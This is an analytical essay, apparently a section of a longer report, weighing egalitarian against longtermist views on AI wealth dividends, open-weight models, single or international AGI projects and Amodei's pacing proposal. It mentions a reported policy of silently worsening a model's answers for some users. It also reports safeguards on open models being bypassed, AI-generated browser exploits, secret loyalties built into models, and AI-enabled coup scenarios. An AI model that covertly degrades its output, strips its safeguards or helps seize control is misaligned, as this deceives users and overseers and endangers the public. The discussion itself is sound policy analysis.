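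Schmidt and Juijn use a gain of 0.3 points in life satisfaction for each doubling of income, which allows a rough comparison. An American with $40,000 a year would gain about 0.03 points from the national dividend, while someone living on exactly $3 a day would gain about 0.33 points from the payment to the poorest. In total, the poorest would gain about 25 times as much from their payment as Americans would from the national dividend. This somewhat exaggerates the difference because it assumes every American has the same income, and it ignores the cost of delivering the money. Even so, an equal payment to everyone in the world would raise total life satisfaction among the 800 million poorest people alone by over three times as much as the national dividend would among all Americans.

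Prioritarians should therefore much prefer a global version. Egalitarians who think inequality is bad in itself have a similar reason to prefer it, since a national dividend in a rich country could widen the gap between countries while narrowing the gap within that country. This reason doesn't apply to egalitarians who think justice only concerns fellow citizens.

Economic gaps between countries may already be widening. Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) reports that the IMF expects the AI boom and high energy costs to widen these gaps. The headline figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the largest economies would account for most of the world's growth even if every country grew at the same rate. Trammell and Patel's argument about the end of catch-up growth is a better reason for concern.

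A global dividend would be much harder to achieve. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar says rich countries now send a minuscule share of their wealth to poor ones. She expects rich countries to share some AI wealth with their own citizens, but worries that people elsewhere could starve. Trammell and Patel call the hope of redistribution between countries "even more utopian" than the hope of a global capital tax. The Windfall Clause can send money across borders without a treaty, which is its clearest advantage for egalitarians. *Democratising AI* (2023) gives another argument for paying people everywhere. AI companies earn money from training data that people produced over centuries, so the payment would partly be compensation for that work.

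Longtermists have less reason to care how widely the money spreads. In Forethought's auction model, sharing power among more than about a million holders adds almost nothing, and a few thousand dollars a year would not make anyone a powerholder in the model's sense. Longtermists might still prefer a global version if it made countries less likely to fight over AI, as O'Keefe and colleagues hope.

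A longtermist may also worry about who would gain if only some countries taxed capital. In a fully automated economy, factories could go almost anywhere, and the country that attracted the most investment might outgrow all the others combined. If democracies taxed capital and an autocracy did not, the tax could help the autocracy become dominant. An egalitarian should worry about this too, but might accept more risk in return for large benefits to people who are poor now.

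### From wealth to political control

The longtermist case for sharing wealth depends on AI making a few people extremely rich, and on those people turning their money into political influence, then into control, and finally into control that nobody can reverse.

The first two steps are easy to believe. Rich people and companies already pay for lobbying and election campaigns, and Schmidt and Juijn found it plausible that wealthy groups can capture public institutions. The third step is more doubtful, because even the richest people today cannot decide a major policy alone.

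Hadshar thinks AI would weaken the limits on what money can buy. Today, a billionaire who wants a large workforce has to find people with the right skills, persuade them to do the work and coordinate them, and some will refuse to do things they consider wrong. AI systems could be copied as fast as the owner could pay for computing power, and they might do work that people would refuse.

She describes how control could then change hands while elections continued. Small groups inside the parties choose the candidates, with help from AI systems that favour the companies that built them. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by offering better state payments, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what the public believes. In this scenario, sharing wealth helps keep people from objecting to the concentration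 of power.

Countries with large oil revenues provide the best evidence that democracy can suffer when a government's income doesn't depend on workers. A government funded by oil depends less on its citizens' work and taxes, and many such governments are autocratic. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil provides about 70 percent of government revenue in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea, where the ruling family treats the state as its own property. It provides about 30 percent in Norway, which is a healthy democracy.

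Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, in which case today's democracies may survive automation. But if the reason was that Norway still got most of its revenue elsewhere, today's democracies may not survive, since AI could eventually provide nearly all of a government's revenue. A handful of countries is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right. Even the Gulf states depend on workers, many of them migrants, so there is no precedent for a government that needs almost nobody's labor.

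The evidence shows that concentrated wealth can weaken accountability, but there is much less evidence on whether the effect would be permanent or whether a dividend would prevent it. A tax that took 20 percent of a $10 trillion fortune would leave its owner with $8 trillion, more than enough to influence any election. Redistribution would protect institutions only if a government broke up the largest fortunes instead of just taking a share of them. Rules on political spending or media ownership might protect institutions as well at a lower cost. Longtermists should therefore regard most dividend proposals as a mild improvement, but a poor use of money compared with preventing coups.

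Trammell and Patel's argument suggests a more direct reason for longtermists to worry. If people can no longer catch up by working, the distribution of wealth at the time of automation could itself become locked in, especially if AI-run trusts never depart from their founders' instructions. A longtermist who expected this would care a great deal about who owned capital in the decades before full automation, and less about annual payments afterwards.

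### Payments without power

A person who lives on payments from a government or a company may be comfortable but still depend on whoever decides whether to pay. Hadshar contrasts such payments with labour, which nobody can take from workers and which they can withhold by striking.

On Pettit's view, people who live on dividends that someone else could stop at will are dominated, even if the dividends are generous and never stop. Relational egalitarians therefore have a much weaker reason than prioritarians to support dividends. Prioritarians should worry too, because a payment that can be withdrawn is worth less than a guaranteed one to someone with no other income.

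Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 out of a fund built from oil revenue. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend to help close a budget deficit, and the state's Supreme Court later ruled that residents had no automatic right to it. But Alaskans could still defend the dividend by voting, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had campaigned on larger payments. Without elections, they would have had to rely on the governor's goodwill to keep the dividend.

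Owning capital might give people more security than receiving payments. Trammell and Patel argue that only redistributing capital itself would keep economic power widely spread. Otherwise, they say, the state might as well own everything and share out the income. Shareholders can sell their shares, vote at company meetings and expect courts to protect their property. A public wealth fund gives its beneficiaries fewer of these powers, because officials manage the shares and cast the votes. A government that used such a fund to control the largest AI companies could concentrate power further.

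Share ownership has weaknesses too. Small shareholders rarely influence a company, and some would sell their shares and lose their only source of income. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might need to limit how fast people can spend their capital. Property rights also depend on courts and police, so shares would offer little protection against a ruler whose AI systems controlled both.

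Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive the loss of workers' economic power, because people can also have real power through their ability to cause destruction, and that ability may remain widespread. A commenter on their essay replied that a self-interested state would treat such a population as a danger to be reduced, and that weapons which kill people would not threaten a state run mostly by machines. The commenter's argument is more convincing. A threat of mass destruction is a poor foundation for equal citizenship, and longtermists would have reason to want that ability removed.

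Relational egalitarians and longtermists would therefore gain more from secure voting rights and courts that AI owners cannot control than from a larger payment. A dividend could help maintain those rights and courts, because people with a secure income can afford to organise, support independent newspapers and refuse a bribe. It could also weaken them if citizens accepted it in exchange for their political rights. A prioritarian might find that exchange tempting for someone living on $3 a day, because an extra $1,250 a year would more than double their income.

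## Releasing model weights openly

A company cannot take back an AI model once people have downloaded it, whereas a government can stop paying a dividend. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access. Several Chinese companies publish theirs as open weights, which anyone can download and modify, and Amazon did the same with its Ergo model in December 2026. Open release spreads power, but it also gives criminals and terrorists the same models as everyone else.

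### What open release spreads

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, also describes what users gain from open weights. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sharing patients' records, and a university can adapt one to a language that companies neglect. The developer cannot later change or withdraw copies that users have already downloaded.

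This independence matters most to relational egalitarians. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes a 2026 Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when users appeared to be training a rival system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected, but the users' only protection was the company's willingness to listen, which is the kind of dependence that Pettit calls domination.

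The means of building AI remain concentrated among a few actors. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

Running the best open models is expensive too. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of nearly 70 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Even Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, ran short of computing power. It stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model for customers, which gives those customers a choice of supplier, but every supplier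 needs chips and data centres.

An organisation can keep its copy of a model forever, but it gets the next one only if the developer chooses to release it. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, describes their adoption as "brutally concentrated", so a customer who escapes dependence on an American company may come to depend on a Chinese one. The Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* calls open source insufficient because today's technology giants grew even though most of their core products had open-source alternatives. Konwinski proposes a research commons with its own large supply of computing power, though he accepts that it could not match the biggest companies' budgets.

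### How far behind open models are

Open weights limit a company's power only if open models are nearly as good as its own. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days by finding, for each open model, the first publicly available closed model that matched its score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

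Open models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity than in general ability. In October, Barry estimated the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI. AISI's estimate in July was four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open model whose weights were released in November with a closed model from June, and concludes that the gap has broadly held. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

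Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Kimi K3.1 Pro could therefore be much further behind the systems that an AI company's own staff use, and those staff are the people who would start a coup from inside the company.

The power a lead gives also depends on how fast AI is improving. If the best systems can do *g* times as much work each year as the year before, a lead of *L* months makes the leader's system *g*<sup>*L*/12</sup> times as productive as its rival's.

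| Yearly growth | Advantage from a three-month lead | Advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |

If AI systems greatly speed up AI research, a lag that hardly matters today could become decisive. Open developers might also stop releasing weights once their models were valuable enough to keep private.

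### Cheaper access and cheaper attacks

Egalitarians have good reason to like open models because they are cheap. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per word as Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). AISI found much larger differences between some older models. On cybersecurity tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. The price gap may differ for other work, but savings of that size could decide whether a poor country's health ministry can afford to use AI.

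Someone who lives on $3 a day would mostly benefit from open weights indirectly, through a better clinic or school. Their government would also gain some security, since a diplomatic dispute could cut off public services that run on a foreign company's closed model.

Attackers also use cheap open models. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* of a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers combine software designed for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Some of the attacks would therefore have happened without open weights. The NCSC also found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything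 it had seen.

That is reassuring for a bank with a security department, but less so for a rural clinic, which may have one overworked technician and computers that nobody has updated for years. Such delays can quickly become dangerous. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to produce working attacks on six Firefox browser releases, at about $1,000 each. The attacks relied on flaws for which Mozilla had published fixes that had not yet reached users, so whoever installs updates last stays exposed longest. Losing the same sum also hurts a poor victim more than a rich one, so a prioritarian could oppose a release that saved money for many people if it caused even a modest number of thefts from the very poor.

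Open models can help defenders as well, since a clinic's technician could use one to look for weaknesses. How the two effects balance is still unclear. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, wrote in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos, a closed model with strong hacking abilities, had become public in April. A run of serious software flaws that people called "Black October" followed weeks later. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the claim but is "nervous about it", and expects an expensive change in how people maintain software. Companies with large technology budgets can probably manage that change, but an egalitarian should want to know who will pay for it everywhere else.

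### The split among longtermists

Longtermists would worry less about thefts and hospital outages, because societies recover from them. They fear that a model could help a small group start an engineered pandemic or something equally destructive. If a company finds that someone is using its closed model for this, it can ban the user, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, so one mistaken release could remain dangerous as long as the world lacked a defence.

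Other longtermists worry more that a few people will control the best systems. Open weights reduce exclusive access, one of the risk factors for an AI-enabled coup. They also help outsiders detect secret loyalties by letting them study a model's internals instead of only questioning it. But developers can publish weights without the training data, where Lamerton and Roger found the more promising evidence of tampering. A plotter could also build a secret loyalty into an open model and distribute the altered copy.

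Suppose a release raises the chance of human extinction by *e* and lowers the chance of a permanent dictatorship by *c*. If such a dictatorship would destroy a fraction *k* of the future's value, and extinction all of it, the release is worthwhile for a longtermist only if

*ck* > *e*

If *k* is one half, a release that cut the risk of dictatorship by 0.2 percentage points (*c*) would be worthwhile only if it raised the risk of extinction by less than 0.1 points (*e*). Nobody can measure *c* or *e* well, so two longtermists with the same values could disagree about whether to publish a model. An egalitarian who gives less weight to extinction would still care about *e*, because extinction would kill people alive today.

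### Resilience or restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for openness in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare nonproliferation with resilience. Nonproliferation means limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI, to keep it away from dangerous people. Some of its supporters would license a few developers or run one central project. Resilience means assuming that AI will spread and making society better able to withstand misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, and count competition from open models as part of it.

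Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that nonproliferation can work for long. The knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and the cost of matching any given system keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive. If nonproliferation did work, society would depend on a few suppliers, and one flaw or bad decision could affect everybody. They also argue that a model often lacks the context needed to identify a harmful request. For example, an email asking a colleague to open a document may be ordinary office work or the start of a fraud. Email filters and bank checks can use that context, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put more of the defences there.

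Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang disagree in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want governments to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists, as they already do with fissile material and chemical weapons. They doubt that defenders can always keep up. The operators of power grids and water systems often leave known flaws unrepaired for years, partly because they can't easily shut the systems down.

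Much of this disagreement is about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, since organisations are slow to adopt new technology. Attackers, however, don't have to wait for procurement approval. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and the NCSC dates the rise in attacks to September. The timing suggests that criminals adopt AI faster than hospitals and water companies do, though it doesn't prove that this model caused the rise.

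The case for resilience is stronger in fields where defenses can be deployed quickly. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, even if some owners ignore it, while vaccinating billions of people against a new virus takes many months. Someone could therefore reasonably accept open models that are good at hacking but oppose open models that could help design a pandemic pathogen.

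### Delaying release

One compromise is to publish the weights only after defenders have had time to prepare. Anthropic's Glasswing programme for Claude Mythos Preview shows what defenders can achieve in such a period. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the programme's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after the programme began, the researchers judged that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities.

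A five-month delay protects people who update within that time, but after a flaw is found, somebody has to write a repair and users have to install it. The Firefox experiment shows that publishing the repair can itself help attackers.

Open developers currently wait days between selling access to a model and publishing its weights. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. A longer delay would work only if every developer with a comparable model observed it. If five such developers each had an independent 90 percent chance of complying, there would be a 59 percent chance that all five complied.

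Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that advances in open models had made restricting closed ones largely pointless. That was premature. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2, probably the best open model for hacking at its release, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Defenders can use a lead of a few months even if they can't extend it.

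But any delay in releasing weights also lengthens the period in which only a few companies have the best systems. Adding six months to a three-month lag would triple it. The longer wait matters little to an egalitarian who mainly wants cheap AI for schools and clinics, but it matters a lot to a longtermist who fears a coup during that period.

### Safeguards that resist removal

Developers could avoid choosing between speed and safety if they could publish models whose safeguards stayed in place. But most models learn late in training to refuse dangerous requests, and AISI says this kind of safeguard is often easy to reverse once the weights are public.

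Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to undo, with disappointing results. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues retested two of the best-known methods. Both had looked strong in their inventors' experiments, but small changes to the tests made them fail. A safeguard on a closed model can have the same weakness, but the model's developer can repair it.

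A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of several models with 6.9 billion weights each. The filtering did not make the models worse at unrelated tasks, and they resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge more than ten times as well as models given safeguards after training. But the models could still use the missing information if a user supplied it, for example through a search tool. They were also far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo, and a larger model might be able to work out some of what its developers had left out.

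Filtering training data probably works better against biological misuse than against hacking. A model can write excellent software without knowing how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but finding a security flaw takes much the same skill as finding any other bug, so removing one ability would damage the other.

Leading open models have not benefited much from this research. In its 2026 tests, AISI found that safeguards barely interfered with its attempts to use GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in another evaluation. Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic, which makes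 Claude, competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM, but AISI does not, and its findings on GLM-5.2 are similar. These results don't show that strong safeguards are impossible, since a developer in a hurry to publish may not have tried to build them.

### Which models to open

Egalitarians and longtermists can both support the open release of models that would give attackers little help, but egalitarians have the stronger reason to. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer with a good graphics card matched the best systems from a year or less earlier. Such a model can help a teacher prepare lessons or a nurse translate instructions, but it does little to restrain a company with far better systems of its own.

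Longtermists who fear concentration of power would want the newest and most capable models to be open, but these models could also do the most damage, so longtermists who fear pandemics more would want them closed. Egalitarians have less at stake in the newest models, because the people they most want to help would lose little by waiting a year. They would also want protection against ordinary hacking and fraud before release, while longtermists would prioritize safeguards against biological weapons.

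Donors face an easier choice than developers. The Future of Life Institute has paid the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, to prepare a call for research on safeguards that resist removal. This research is useful to both egalitarians and longtermists because it would let developers share more models at less risk. Helping hospitals and water companies install security updates would also be worthwhile on both views, whatever developers decide to publish. Egalitarians have the stronger reason to fund this help in poor countries, where the same money can protect people who have the least to fall back on.

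## One AI project or a few licensed developers

Keeping the best models private still leaves several companies racing to build them. Some plans would end the race by combining all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks, into one project. Milder plans keep several developers but let a government inspect them and stop dangerous work. A single project would be an extreme concentration of power, but longtermists whose priority is preventing extinction have serious reasons to consider one.

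### The safety case for concentration

80,000 Hours ranks extreme concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems, but lists three ways it could reduce other risks. A sole developer would have less reason to skimp on safety because it would have no rivals. If one country held all the power, the great powers could not go to war. Fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons if only one actor had dangerous models.

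Having several rival developers raises the chance that at least one loses control of a dangerous system. If each of five developers independently has a 2 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 10 percent. A single project would have to be almost five times as likely to lose control as each company to be equally dangerous. The single project's advantage shrinks if the five companies use similar methods, because they would then tend to fail together or not at all. But racing would make each company more careless, which would increase that advantage.

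Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis extends the worry about misuse to technology in general. It holds that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing terrible crimes, and no global authority can reliably stop states from acting against the common interest. People's motives also vary so much that somebody will probably want to use whatever weapons exist. Leaving the semi-anarchic condition would take far stronger preventive policing and global governance. Besides terrorism, Bostrom considers arms races in which whoever strikes first wins, and profitable processes with disastrous side effects for the whole world.

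According to *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population (1.2 billion people today) or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. Egalitarians who discount extinction should therefore still take the hypothesis seriously, while longtermists also have to ask whether civilisation would recover.

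Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He finds only a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance and preventive policing, one that other reasons could outweigh (quoted in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*). The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubts that mass destruction is becoming easier for small groups and warns against relying too much on governance. If the hypothesis is true, the world would need a way to prevent destruction, but a treaty with strong inspectors might provide one without a single government or company owning the best AI.

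80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international agreements and better technical safeguards could also reduce these risks. It adds that the struggle to become the sole power could be more dangerous than the current competition, since people take bigger risks when the winner gets everything.

### What one Western project would change

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how centralisation would affect racing, security and power. A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. Rivalry also has some safety benefits, because companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

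A single project's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power could lengthen the American lead, which would give the project more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might pool its own resources in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause.

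One project would probably be easier to protect from theft than several, and it could have the government's best security. It would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would try harder to steal from it, and might start sooner.

A single project would more clearly concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct, which would also make secret loyalties easier to hide. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, since no competitor would take its customers. It would probably also have closer ties to the government than any of several companies would, because there is only one president to deal with.

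The project's designers could try to limit the damage by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, or by forbidding it to lobby or invest in the media. Forethought thinks these protections would be weaker than competition. A project without rivals can change its policy because it doesn't have to serve its customers to survive, as competing companies do.

In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the US government places all American AI development under a council of officials and executives after a breakthrough in 2029. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2035 the company's executives could seize control openly but don't need to, because their systems already draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options.

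Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, though it calls the overall effect very unclear. It expects centralisation to do little to reduce the risk of AI takeover, largely because China would speed up its own AI development. A longtermist with the same values who expected China to respond more cautiously could reach the opposite conclusion.

### An international project

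Several governments could instead share one project, so that no single country controlled it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that whoever first develops AGI becomes, in effect, a world government, and argues that this strengthens the case for a project led by a coalition of democracies under a time-limited agreement. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Other countries, including China, could join. Nobody could use more than a set amount of computation to train a model without the project's approval.

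Votes would follow ownership, which the draft divides like this:

| Owners | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founding members | 15% |
| Later members and private investors | 23% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |

The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, so it could settle ordinary decisions alone and the other owners could never outvote it. Major decisions would include when to release a model and how to stop the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so any four founders could block one.

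The proposal also divides physical control. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could disable the data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights and distribute parts among the founders, perhaps with a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. To require six of nine keyholders, for example, the method hides a secret number *s* in a formula

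*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *a*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sup>2</sup> + … + *a*<sub>5</sub>*x*<sup>5</sup>

with randomly chosen coefficients, and gives each keyholder one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and so reveal *s*, while five reveal nothing about it. This would protect stored copies from a thief or a single disloyal government. It would do less against whoever runs the data centres, because a model normally has to be decrypted before it can work.

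Longtermists who worry about dictatorship should prefer this project to a purely American one. But a US administration that abandoned the treaty would still have half the computing power on its own territory. The other founders' switches would be an important protection, but Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept them. Forethought suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own.

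Poor countries would have very little influence. Half of the 10 percent reserved for countries in good standing would be split equally among them, and the other half by population. If 190 countries qualified, one with 240 million people would own about 0.18 percent. Per person, Americans would own about 200 times as much. If the project earned $1 trillion a year, the reserved share would come to $12.50 for each person in the world.

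Members would also promise countries outside the project not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. To stay in good standing, these countries could not train large models without permission, and members would vote on whether they had complied. A relational egalitarian would object that most of humanity would depend on the members' judgement. Forethought accepts that the plan underrepresents most people, but doubts that the United States would agree to less influence. It tentatively favours an international project, but has more doubts than when it first wrote the proposal, partly because well-regulated private development might concentrate power less.

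### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a law to regulate private development in the United States. The plan has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models.
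- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
- A company could not use a much more capable model to improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days.
- The government could block the release of a model, its internal use or its training if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

The power to block training would work much like licensing, since a company could build a frontier model only while the government allowed it. The waiting period, which an agency could extend substantially, is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

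Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Anthropic has voluntarily begun to follow some of his plan, including a 14-day wait, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that 14 days falls far short of Amodei's recommendation and points to pressure from investors. It also reports that the training delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

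Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how much time these measures would gain. The estimates are very uncertain.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| A wait of 60–90 days for every new model | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5–5 months until it can do nearly all office work |
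| A wait of 14 days for every new model | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
| Delaying one training run by six weeks | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He argues that the driver needs to stop, and that slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour is no solution.

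Slowing down could also limit the power of whichever company is ahead, since a lead of a few months is worth less when AI improves more slowly. Anthropic's voluntary wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. If a law worked the same way, a rival that was catching up would not have to wait. A company with a 90-day lead that had to wait 90 days could then start using its new model for research only when its rival had one just as good. But executives could still use the model for strategy or hacking before then, so the wait would only partly protect against a coup.

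### Whether the rules would entrench incumbents

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but businesses making many small, customised models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

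Fixed costs favour large companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.04 percent of annual revenue at a company earning $50 billion and 20 percent at one earning $100 million. How serious the problem is depends on which models the law covers. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic counted a model as frontier if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. David Sacks objected that this is about a hundredth of what leading models use (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). In an October post, he said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

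A higher threshold would therefore answer much of the objection, though lawmakers would have to keep raising it. If the computation in a start-up's training runs tripled each year, it would grow from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about four years. But a threshold based only on computation could miss dangerous small models. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about such models, especially those that users can download and modify.

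People can sincerely want slower development and still support rules that protect the largest companies. Some who want it reject the accusation of hidden motives. O'Callahan (2026), for example, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that the people he knows who signed a July petition on the subject are sincere, and they may well be.

Anthropic's draft drew criticism for being too weak as well as too burdensome. Safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic promised changes. Its head of federal affairs said the draft did not include everything the company wanted to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). An industry can also benefit from weak rules, particularly if they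 replace stronger ones.

Amodei's November plan guards against this in two ways. Federal law should mainly set minimum standards, leaving states free to regulate more strictly in most areas, and companies that comply with the law should still be liable for harm they carelessly cause, according to the passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both provisions would leave people outside Washington and the industry with some power over AI companies.

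Some critics object to letting the industry set its own terms at all. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors are effective because the state can impose serious penalties, a power that independent monitors invited in by a company lack. Karpf adds that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for a slowdown.

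The November plan partly meets this objection, because evaluators would have a legal right of access and the government could block dangerous work. These powers would restrain the biggest companies most. The testing requirements could still entrench those companies if the law also covered small developers, or if the companies chose and paid their own testers. Congress had passed no such law by early December. Individual states have led AI regulation so far (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

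A president could also abuse the power to block training by using it against a company that had criticised the government, or by exempting an ally. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because no one can measure the risks well, but he would still rather let the government decide than trust the companies. He is more enthusiastic about limiting how much computing power companies use for AI research. A numerical limit would also leave officials less room for favouritism.

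### How longtermists and egalitarians divide

Suppose a single project would reduce the chance of human extinction by 1 percentage point but increase the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 3 points. A longtermist should accept the project only if the dictatorship would destroy less than a third of the future's value. Extinction-first longtermists are more likely to think it would destroy so little than longtermists who care most about the quality of the future. Two longtermists could also disagree if one thought, as Forethought does, that centralisation would hardly reduce the risk of AI takeover.

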